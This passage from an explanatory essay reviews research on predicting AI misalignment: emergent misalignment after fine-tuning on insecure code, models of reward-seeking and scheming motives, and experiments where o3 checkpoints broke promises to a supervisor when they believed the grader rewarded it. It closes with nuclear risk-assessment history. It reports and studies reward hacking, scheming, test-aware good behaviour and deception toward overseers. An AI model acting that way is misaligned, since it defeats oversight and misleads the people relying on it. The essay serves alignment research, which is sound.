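and raised ε from zero. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster in every set-up. They also took the narrow solution, removed the penalty and carried on training, and the model became generally misaligned.

Some of this follows from how the researchers made the narrow model. As a commenter pointed out, adding a second objective normally makes a model worse at the first, so we would expect the narrow model to have a higher loss on the medical data. Once the penalty is gone, training moves towards the lower loss. Still, training didn't have to end at the general solution. A model that recognised medical questions perfectly could give the same bad medical advice as the general model and behave well elsewhere without a higher loss.

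In the comments, one of the post's authors suggested that imperfect recognition of medical questions might be the reason. Suppose the general model gives every bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.9, while the narrow model gives 0.95 for the 95% of questions it recognises as medical and 0.01 for the rest. The narrow model's average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903. But the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, which rises steeply as the probability approaches zero, so the narrow model's average loss is 0.28 and the general model's is 0.11. The author did not claim to have shown that this happens.

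### Does this confirm a simplicity argument?

The experiments are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on these data favours the general solution. In support of this, Wang and colleagues found that rewarding bad advice in one subject made models broadly misaligned even in reinforcement learning, where a model has no examples to copy. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. They also found a feature inside GPT-4o that they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

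But Soligo and Turner chose their measure of simplicity after they knew which solution the models had learned, and a different reasonable measure gives the opposite answer. They mention in a footnote that the general solution's KL divergence from the original model is about twice the narrow solution's, on both medical and general questions. The narrow solution is therefore simpler if simplicity means staying close to the original behaviour, as in Qureshi's intuition, while the general one is simpler if it means reaching a low loss with a small change to the weights. Choosing a language for description lengths raises the same difficulty. The post also doesn't explain why language models have such a broad and efficient representation of misalignment, which someone would have needed to know to predict the result.

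The narrow solution isn't always hard to reach, either. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout fine-tuning on insecure code. In one run, the large open model DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 but was not yet significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. On average, models that became misaligned had learned 93% of the task before the misalignment was detectable. Some of these early copies may only have looked narrow. Under prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, one model's early copy did about as badly as its fully trained version, but the early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did as well as the copy trained on secure code.

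### What a prediction would have had to say

To turn the simplicity argument into a prediction, researchers would have had to specify the starting model, the training data and method, the test questions and the scoring rule, as well as which behaviours would change and roughly how often. Most importantly, they would have needed a measure of simplicity that they could calculate before the fine-tuning. Efficiency and stability don't qualify, because researchers have to train both solutions to measure them. These measures could support a prediction about the next dataset, if someone wrote it down beforehand.

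Several studies in 2026 tried to predict emergent misalignment from the model before fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded the original model's internal activity on each training prompt and each of 822 test prompts, then used it to measure how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer test prompts. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking, and it was close to zero for models without the fine-tuning.

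The regularity is real, but −0.73 overstates how well one could forecast with it. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes a lot of noise, and reported the layer with the best correlation (many other layers showed the same pattern). Distance also failed as a predictor when they reworded the test questions or added random tokens to the end. A more detailed predictor did better on those, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75, but they had fitted it to answers from the fine-tuned models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise fitted a model to internal activity from before fine-tuning, and it explained 20–50% of the variation in scores on questions held back from the fit. Both methods can predict which questions will get misaligned answers, but only after somebody has fine-tuned the model and scored some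 answers, so Betley's team could not have used either to predict that fine-tuning on insecure code would have this effect at all.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a proper test. The researchers trained three models towards each of 24 traits, such as cooperation, spitefulness and claiming to be sentient, and measured how the other 23 changed. They also asked Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, to forecast the changes without seeing any results. Its best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the measured changes, compared with 0.32 for forecasts based on how the traits go together in people. The forecasts based on people did worst on cases such as cooperation, where training made models more willing to comply with harmful requests and less caring towards users, the reverse of what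 human psychology would suggest.

The best predictor was the result of the same training on the other two models, with a correlation of 0.71. Instructing the model to show the trait and measuring what else changed gave a correlation of 0.58. So theories about how traits are related had some value, but measurements on similar systems were about twice as good. The systems also had to share a training method, because the side effects of reinforcement learning had a correlation of only 0.42 with those of training on examples.

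### One effect, many rates

Emergent misalignment has no single rate, even when it has been measured. The figures below are all for GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code, either alone or mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. The first two are Betley's, and the rest are from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

| Share of insecure code | Test questions | Misaligned answers |
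|---|---|---|
| 100% | Eight selected questions | 20% |
| 100% | 48 questions chosen in advance | 6% |
| 90% | Eight selected questions | Under 0.4% |
| 90% | The same eight, with an instruction to answer as a Python string | 25.0% |
| 20% | The same eight, with that instruction | 22.3% |

A developer who tested the 90% model with the standard questions would conclude that a little ordinary data had removed the misalignment. But the misalignment returns when the prompt includes an instruction about formatting, presumably because the instruction resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found the same effect with one of Betley's controls, a model trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. That model had seemed well behaved, but GPT-4.1 trained on the same data gave misaligned answers when the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose.

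The choice of model matters just as much. Schreiber and Goldstein tried 12 open models and found the effect in both training runs for only two, each with more than 200 billion weights. Three more showed it in one run but not the other, so the same model and data can produce different results. Larger models were more susceptible in their tests. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size across eight models, but their largest had 70 billion weights, so they did not test models as large as the two that showed the effect in both of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs.

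Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average change ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another. The first model has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method may have reached too little of it to have much effect. The second also got worse at ordinary tasks, so some of its bad answers may have come from incompetence rather than misalignment.

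Domingues and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code, the dataset behind the original finding, scored an average of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions. Yet the same models had become noticeably more discriminatory, with a change of 0.18 on that measure. The standard evaluation can also overcount misalignment. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned a small model on harmless, real-life data, and the usual scoring method classed it as emergently misaligned too. When they read the answers, they found that the method was counting several types of response that did not fit the definition.

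## Predicting reward-seeking from how training selects

Emergent misalignment surprised researchers, but some had already expected *reward-seeking*, in which a model chooses actions because it expects the grader to score them well. Carlsmith's 2023 list of models that would do well in training included one that pursues reward itself. The difference between this model and a well-behaved one becomes visible when the grader is wrong. If a programming task includes a faulty test that only an incorrect program can pass, a model that pursues its developers' goals writes the correct program and fails the test, while a reward-seeker writes the incorrect one and passes. Recent attempts to predict such motives start from how reinforcement learning strengthens some tendencies and weakens others, so they at least describe the process that produces the motives.

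### Motives that get themselves reinforced

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat an AI's decisions as the combined result of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the network that influence its behaviour. One pattern in a cleaning robot might make it reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. If reaching for rubbish earns reward, training strengthens the computations that led to it. In the *behavioral selection model*, a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. A motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions the AI believes will bring about a certain result.

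To judge how strongly training favours a motive, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a diagram of causes and effects. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a second network. Passing tests raises the reward, and a higher reward strengthens the motives behind the behaviour. Those motives then have more influence on what the AI does in *deployment*, when people put it to use, which can have further effects in the world, such as more paperclips. An AI might want any of the outcomes in this chain, and training favours that motive if pursuing it also raises the reward.

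How strongly training reinforces a motive can depend on what the AI is able to do. Suppose the AI wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can edit the file, it does so and gets no reward for it, because the training software doesn't read rewards from the log. If it can't, its best way to raise the number is to pass the tests, and training reinforces this motive as strongly as a desire for reward.

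Three kinds of motive can earn the highest possible reward in this example:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward itself, or something else closely tied to getting reinforced, such as influence over the AI's behaviour in deployment.
- Schemers want a later consequence of that influence, such as paperclips.
- A mixture of narrow motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, can also earn full reward if its parts cover every situation in training. For instance, a model might want to pass tests when it writes code and to please the user when it chats.

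A model with the motive that developers intend usually earns less than this maximum, because following instructions sometimes lowers the reward, as with the faulty test. Developers can reduce the difference by fixing the tests. They can also change the instructions during training to match what the grader rewards, a technique called *inoculation prompting*.

### Choosing among equally successful motives

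Since all three kinds of motive produce the same behaviour in training, selection can't determine which will arise. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to the evidence in a Bayesian calculation, which still needs a prior. They also don't expect training to be thorough enough to leave only the most successful motives. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have raised their scores.

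To see how much the prior matters, suppose a model starts out ten times as likely to have the intended motive as each of the other three kinds, and training then favours each of the others five times as strongly as the intended one. The resulting weights are 10, 5, 5 and 5, so the intended motive has a probability of 40%. If all four had started out equally likely, that probability would be about 6%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

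Mallen and Shlegeris list several considerations that might set the prior, and they favour different motives.

| Consideration | What it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Fitness-seekers and schemers | One general motive may take fewer weights than many narrow ones |
| Number of goals | Schemers | Many different long-term goals all lead to scheming |
| Speed | Mixtures, then fitness-seekers | Habits need little reasoning, and a schemer has to work out why reward is useful |
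| Disuse | Fitness-seekers | A schemer that only ever pursues reward in training may lose its other tendencies |
| Earlier training on text | Often the intended motive | The model has already read about how it should behave |

Simplicity and the number of goals may not be separate considerations, as the dispute over counting arguments showed, so someone who favoured schemers on both grounds could be counting the same fact twice. Speed favours a different answer. Without a common scale for these considerations, the model can list serious candidates but not rank them.

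Varied training should favour general motives over a mixture of narrow ones, because a fitness-seeker that can work out what the grader will reward will do well in an unfamiliar kind of task, where narrow motives don't help. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one narrow motive for each may be enough. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model, trained by Anthropic researchers, that aimed to exploit the reward when it wrote code but behaved well in chat.

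### What the basic model leaves out

The basic version assumes that developers train a model once and then release it. Mallen and Shlegeris add a correction because real developers test a model, change the training if they dislike what they find, and test again. For example, developers could test a model by credibly offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. A strict reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to remove this tendency, while a schemer would refuse because it wants to reach deployment. Repeated testing thus works against reward-seekers, but it may favour competent schemers if developers can't recognise them. It can also teach a model to behave well only when it notices a test, which Mallen and Shlegeris think happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

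A LessWrong moderator who recommended the post also objected that the model ignores reflection. An AI that notices a conflict between two of its motives might reason about which to keep, and its training rewards need not determine what it concludes. The moderator expected this to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AI systems. A related problem arises if many copies of an AI share a written memory, because ideas could then spread among them for reasons that have little to do with reward, much as ideas spread among people.

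The order in which a model learns things may matter too. If training punishes a clumsy form of cheating a few times early on, the model may never try a subtler form that would have earned more. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes this as a rich-get-richer effect, in which the final solution can depend on the strategies the model happens to explore first. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model won't be much help if such effects are strong.

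### How rare reward-seeking can be at the start

*Physics of RL* (2026) expresses part of this reasoning in equations. Its author assumes that each attempt at a training task either includes reasoning about the grader or does not. Let p be the share of attempts that do, *a* their average reward, and *b* the average reward of all other attempts. The expected reward is then

p·a + (1 − p)·b

The skill *b* is called local because it comes from habits that help in one *environment* (one type of training task) and may not help in others. The share *p* rises while *a* is greater than *b*. Each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it, and what a model learns in one environment can carry over to others.

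With a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over the local skill if it starts ahead and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it starts level or behind but improves much faster. Adding environments speeds up the learning of anything that carries over between them, so more varied training helps reward-seeking if the habit of thinking about the grader carries over but local skills do not.

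A simplified case shows how much variety might be necessary. Suppose attempts that reason about the grader occur with probability *p* and earn an average reward of *a* = 0.8, while other attempts start at *b* = 0.4. The habit of reasoning about the grader carries over completely between *N* environments, but skill at either kind of attempt doesn't carry over at all. Each of *p*, *a* and *b* is an S-shaped (logistic) function of an underlying number, and training moves these numbers in the direction that most increases expected reward. While *p* is small, 1/*p* falls at a rate of about *N*·(*a* − *b*). Meanwhile, ordinary practice raises *b* from 0.4 to 0.8. With a learning rate of 1, the advantage *a* − *b* adds up to about 1.4 over that time, so training can lower 1/*p* by about 1.4·*N* before the advantage disappears.

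If the model initially reasons about the grader in one attempt in 1,000, 1/p starts at 1,000. One environment lowers it only to 998.6. With 500 environments it falls to about 300, so reward-seeking peaks at one attempt in 300 and declines once ordinary attempts earn more. With 1,000 environments, 1/p could fall by 1,400, more than enough for reward-seeking to take over before ordinary attempts earn more. The threshold for reward-seeking to take over is about 710 environments, and it rises tenfold, to about 7,100, if reward-seeking starts at one attempt in 10,000.

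This inverse relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and *Physics of RL* also reports a roughly straight line. But the numbers depend heavily on the assumed learning rule. In the calculation above, a rare habit spreads slowly because it seldom appears in training. The author compares the model to the *replicator equation* from evolutionary biology, in which a rare type with a given advantage grows by the same percentage however rare it is. With that rule for p, the threshold for a habit that starts at one in 1,000 drops from 710 environments to about five. For a habit that starts a thousand times rarer, the threshold is only about ten.

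The author also simulated up to 10,000 environments that differed in how similar they were and how easily the model could learn them. Reward-seeking still increased with variety, as long as it gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as direct skills. The author adjusted the distances between environments to put the thresholds in a convenient range, and says that only the slopes of the lines mean much. So even if its assumptions hold, the simulation predicts a direction and a rough proportion, but not how many environments would turn a real model into a reward-seeker.

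The assumptions that favour reward-seeking need evidence too. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic probably also carries over well between environments, and someone replied that most useful abstract reasoning skills probably do. If the skills that developers want carry over well, a variety of environments may help those skills instead of reward-seeking. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly does not improve attempts that reason about the grader, which the author calls "probably pretty unrealistic". The author suggests testing the equations on language models in which researchers can set reward-seeking's initial advantage and frequency.

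### Counting how a trait spreads

Training can also spread a trait that the reward ignores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, track this with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. Let s be an answer's trait score, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it does not. Let T be the average score over all the answers a model might give, and let ω be an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in T is then

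ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

The *selection* term, Cov(ω, s), is the covariance of ω and s, which measures how much they vary together. It is positive if the answers that became more likely tend to have the trait. The *transmission* term, E[ω·Δs], is the average change in each answer's score, weighted by ω. It is zero for traits of the output, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model gives it. It can be nonzero for traits measured inside the network, because training may change the internal activity that accompanies the same answer.

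Suppose a model has four equally likely answers, two of which are flattering, so T is 0.5. One of the flattering answers is also correct, and training raises its probability to 40% while lowering each of the others to 20%. Then ω is 1.6 for the correct answer and 0.8 for the rest. The average of ω·s is (1.6 + 0.8)/4 = 0.6. Subtracting the average of ω times the average of s, 1 × 0.5, gives a covariance of 0.1. The share of flattering answers has risen from 50% to 60%, although the reward depended only on correctness. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*.

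They looked for it in a small language model that they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer suggested by someone else, and the model earned reward only for answering correctly. When the suggestions in training were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model learned to ignore wrong ones. When they were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in five of the nine training runs (one of three at 50%, two of three at 75%, and two of three at 90%). The model could learn the arithmetic, since a version trained without suggestions got 99% of the questions right. Runs with the same reward and the same quality of suggestions ended very differently, so even here nobody could have predicted what the model would learn from the reward function alone.

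The sum of the selection terms over training matched the measured change to within 0.016, averaged over the runs in each condition. Calculating ω requires the model from after the training step, so this match is not a forecast. The equation also holds for any change in probabilities, whatever caused it, so the close match mainly shows that the researchers sampled enough answers to estimate the terms well. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a method of accounting and say that forecasting would need further assumptions about how the model changes.

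Another of their experiments comes closer to prediction. Before training a different model on arithmetic word problems, they measured how strongly some of its internal features correlated with reward. During training, positively correlated features generally became more active, negatively correlated ones became less active, and those with a correlation near zero changed little overall. The initial correlation therefore indicated the direction of change. Most of the change happened within the first three to five training steps, and its size varied between features.

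Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, also aims to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, quantifies which training pressures produce the change. The researchers checked it on several models and training set-ups. They argue that such measurements give researchers a common way to test the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread. They also argue that to deal with the cause of misaligned traits, developers need to know which pressures spread them.

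### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker and a well-behaved model are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, textbooks and similar documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) while the developers want ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed.

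The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the *grader gap* as the difference between the two copies in how often they use the feature:

grader gap = rate when the grader wants it and the developers don't − rate when the developers want it and the grader doesn't

If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed its developers' wishes instead would have a negative gap. Comparing two copies helps control for the possibility that fine-tuning on documents about comprehensions makes any model use them more, since this would affect both.

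Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works less well, because models may not believe it or may recognise that they are being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Such reasoning makes a reward-seeker look like a model that cares about users.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each model had been trained to please. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to *reward-hack*, or get high scores by cheating. This training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, consistent with Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat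 less thoroughly.

They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
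|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. A second honesty test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely on average to side with the grader on style during training, although the size of the increase varied.

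A late version might instead be better at absorbing the documents, or more inclined to obey anyone in authority. To test this, the researchers also set other authorities against each other, such as users against developers. The differences in those comparisons stayed small and changed comparatively little over the run, which makes both explanations less likely. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made these versions of o3 more sensitive to what they thought the grader wanted.

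These results are weaker evidence for the toy model, because the comparison varied the amount of training, not its variety. They also don't distinguish fitness-seekers from schemers. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or for some later purpose, and a schemer that thought it was under supervision would also try to please the grader. The results do count against a mixture of habits that ignores the grader, at least on these tasks.

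### Goals that survive later training

Researchers can train small agents many times, so they can study how a sequence of training stages shapes a goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then retrained copies of every agent on each of eight objects, for a total of 108 agents. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

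Agents chose fairly consistently between two such objects, although none had ever earned reward for making that choice. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give every object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. Agents also kept some of their attraction to features that the first stage had rewarded but the second did not.

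Brown and Young explain this with a method called *latent policy gradients*, which represents an agent's preferences by ten numbers. In the method's simplest form, each stage of training adds equally to the values of the goal's features until they reach a fixed total. Suppose the total is 4 and all values start at zero. Training on red crosses gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on red rings, red already contributes 2, so training adds 1 each to red and ring, bringing red to 3 and ring to 1. Cross stays at 2, so a red cross is worth 5 and a red ring 4. The agent would choose the red cross about 73% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only rings. If the two stages had come in the opposite order, the agent would prefer the red ring.

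The full method also accounts for some features being easier to learn than others and for the network confusing one feature with another. Brown and Young fitted it to agents that had trained on a single goal, and it then predicted the preferences of agents that had trained on two goals in sequence. The Price equation cannot make this kind of prediction about a new kind of training by itself. But Brown and Young first needed data from many similar agents to learn which features matter most. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well overall, so order had a real but fairly small effect.

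All the agents shared one network design, with one training run per sequence. They acted in mazes, and none could reason about a grader. The experiment supports the objection that a selection model should take account of a system's history, but it provides little evidence about whether history makes language models more or less likely to seek reward.

### From a trend to a rate

The o3 experiment supports an ordering, since later versions were more sensitive to the grader than earlier ones. Its percentages are measured frequencies, but they come from particular tests run after researchers had given the model false beliefs. The 87% is not the share of ordinary requests on which o3 would break a promise, let alone the share of AI systems that will become reward-seekers.

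Other measurements use different units. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%, so some of these actions came without visible reasoning about the grader. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it, so the 5% is not a rate of reward-seeking and isn't directly comparable with the o3 figures. Højmark's team treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified set of inputs, so the rate can change with the inputs.

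Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* goes further and argues that there is no particular reason to think reward-seeking is the most likely fitness-seeking motive, and that it is far from certain any such motive will arise. There is some reason to expect one, because AI systems already cheat on tests and play down problems to score well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes this conduct as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

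Newer models may also differ from o3. Bronson Schoen, who worked on the o3 study, commented that OpenAI almost certainly did not train the o3 models alongside other agents, but presumably did train later models that way. Estimating a rate per trained model would require many separate training runs, and all of the o3 versions came from the same run.

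## Reactor accidents and Shuttle losses, estimated from their parts

Nobody has trained enough AI models to count how many become reward-seekers. Reactor engineers in the early 1970s had a similar problem, because no commercial reactor of the type they were assessing had ever melted its core. But they knew how often pumps, valves and pipes fail. *Probabilistic risk assessment* combines such figures to estimate how often a whole system will fail, including in ways nobody has yet seen. Reactors have since run long enough to test some of the estimates.

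Earlier estimates were much cruder. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts about an accident in which a reactor loses its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the sealed building around the reactor fail. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission put the probability at about one in a million per *reactor-year* (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In 1966 General Electric also arrived at one in a million. It expected each of three major subsystems to fail once in a hundred years, and multiplied 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 (Raju, 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*).

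### From pipes and pumps to a core melt

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began a far more detailed calculation, directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The work took 60 people three years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the project and published the result, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. Its central question was how often a reactor's fuel would overheat and melt, since only a melt could release large amounts of radioactivity. American reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt.

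Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and splits in two wherever a safety system could work or fail. Each path through the tree is a possible accident. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that path leads to a melt once in 100,000 reactor-years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives an example in which three paths end in core damage, and the total risk is the sum of their probabilities.

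A *fault tree* gives the probability that each safety system fails. It works backwards from the failure to its possible causes. If either of two pumps could cool the reactor, the cooling fails only when both do, so an "and" gate joins the two pump failures. If both pumps draw water through one valve, a failure of that valve is enough to stop the cooling, so an "or" gate connects it to the tree. The team filled in the trees with data on component failures, operator errors and maintenance errors. They could then estimate how often a system would fail even if no such system had ever failed completely.

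The Reactor Safety Study calculated that a core melt would happen about once in 20,000 reactor-years, which gives a chance of about one in 200 each year with 100 reactors running. It said its accident probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, so the core-melt estimate ranges from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 per reactor-year. The study conceded that it couldn't prove it had included every important path to an accident, but judged that its systematic search made a serious omission unlikely.

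### Two pumps and a shared cause

When the project began, engineers already knew that such calculations tended to give failure rates lower than those seen in practice. One possible reason is the arithmetic used for backup systems.

Suppose two pumps each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million times. But a flood, a power cut or a mistake by the same maintenance worker could stop both. This is a *common-cause failure*. If q is the probability that a given pump fails and β is the share of its failures that come from a shared cause, then

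P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 1/1,000 and β = 10%, the first term is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The pumps therefore fail together about a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Even a β of 0.1% would double the independent estimate.

| Arrangement | All pumps fail, if independent | All pumps fail, if 10% of failures have a shared cause |
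|---|---|---|
| Two pumps | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Three pumps | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Two pumps, each ten times as reliable | 1 in 100,000,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

If pump failures were independent, a third pump would make the system a thousand times safer, but it hardly helps if the shared cause stops all three. Testing the pumps one at a time can't reveal this, because each pump fails once in 1,000 times whether or not the failures are independent. Someone has to record how often pumps fail on the same occasion. Knowing of no connection between the failures is not a good reason to assume they are independent.

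Raju gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about one in 100 billion. In 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

### What the reviewers trusted

Rasmussen's team built a separate model for common causes, but critics attacked this and much else in the study. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group that included both critics and defenders. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that they could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The poor treatment of common causes probably made it too low. But the study also ignored the ability of operators to improvise during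 an accident, as they had in a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and used many of the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer, both of which tended to raise the figure. The reviewers were sure only that the error bounds were "greatly understated".

They accepted that a probability can be calculated without having seen the event, and wrote that nobody needs data to believe that a symmetrical coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. People with enough experience can also judge probabilities accurately. For example, the final odds at a racetrack match the results very well over time. But a reactor is much more complicated than a coin, and nobody had seen hundreds of core melts from which to learn to judge their probability.

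After the review, the NRC announced that it did not consider the study's estimates of overall risk reliable. Science Applications, Inc., a consulting firm that had worked on WASH-1400, disagreed about the direction of the error. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average figures were most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. But the firm agreed that the error bounds were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

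Lewis and colleagues had more confidence in the study's ranking of accidents. The study had found that a problem with check valves, which let water flow only one way, contributed most to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor. Engineers had already dealt with the valve problem by the time of the review, without needing to know the true rate of core melts.

A ranking of paths can be right even if every estimate is wrong by the same factor. Suppose the study puts one path at one in 50,000 and another at one in 500,000. If both figures are five times too low, the first path is still ten times as likely as the second. But if a neglected common cause makes only the second path 100 times as likely as estimated, its rate is one in 5,000, which makes it more likely than the first.

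An accident soon supported the ranking. WASH-1400 had found that small coolant leaks, human error and *transients* (disturbances that require the reactor to shut down) contributed a lot to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. Six months later, in March 1979, the water supply to the steam generators failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The NRC's history of the project, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), describes the study as "rescued by a major reactor accident".

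This accident combined three things the study had already singled out, though one accident can't confirm an entire ranking. The study did less well on external causes. It concluded that earthquakes and fires added very little to the risk, but the reviewers were not convinced. At Fukushima, an earthquake and the tsunami that followed caused meltdowns in three reactors. Rasmussen's team had assessed American plants, so Fukushima doesn't directly refute their conclusion, but it supports the reviewers' doubts.

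### Comparing the estimate with the record

The Three Mile Island accident happened sooner than the estimated melt rate would suggest. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors. At a rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time is only 1.5%. But stopping the count just after an accident exaggerates the rate, and American plants then ran for decades without another melt.

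Worldwide, commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012, and Raju counts eight reactors that had suffered significant melting. They include the three at Fukushima, which some people prefer to count as one accident. At the WASH-1400 rate, one would expect about 0.8 melts in that many reactor-years.

This comparison mixes reactor designs, though. Three of the eight reactors, at Chernobyl and at Saint-Laurent in France, used graphite to slow the neutrons in their cores, and WASH-1400 did not cover graphite reactors. If we leave them out and count Fukushima once, three accidents remain. If the expected number is 0.8, the chance of at least three is about 4%. The discrepancy is somewhat larger than this suggests, because the 0.8 is based on 15,247 reactor-years that still include the graphite reactors.

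Other counts give similar rates. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports three to five core-damage events in 10,000–15,000 reactor-years. After Fukushima, Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. They used accident lists from a newspaper and an energy researcher because the International Atomic Energy Agency does not publish one.

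| Estimate or count | Reactor-years per core melt |
|---|---|
| WASH-1400, main estimate | 20,000 |
| WASH-1400, upper bound on the risk | 4,000 |
| Raju, eight reactors | 1,906 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 2,541 |
| The same, without the graphite reactors | 5,082 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 3,704 |
| *Exploring the limits* | 2,000–5,000 |

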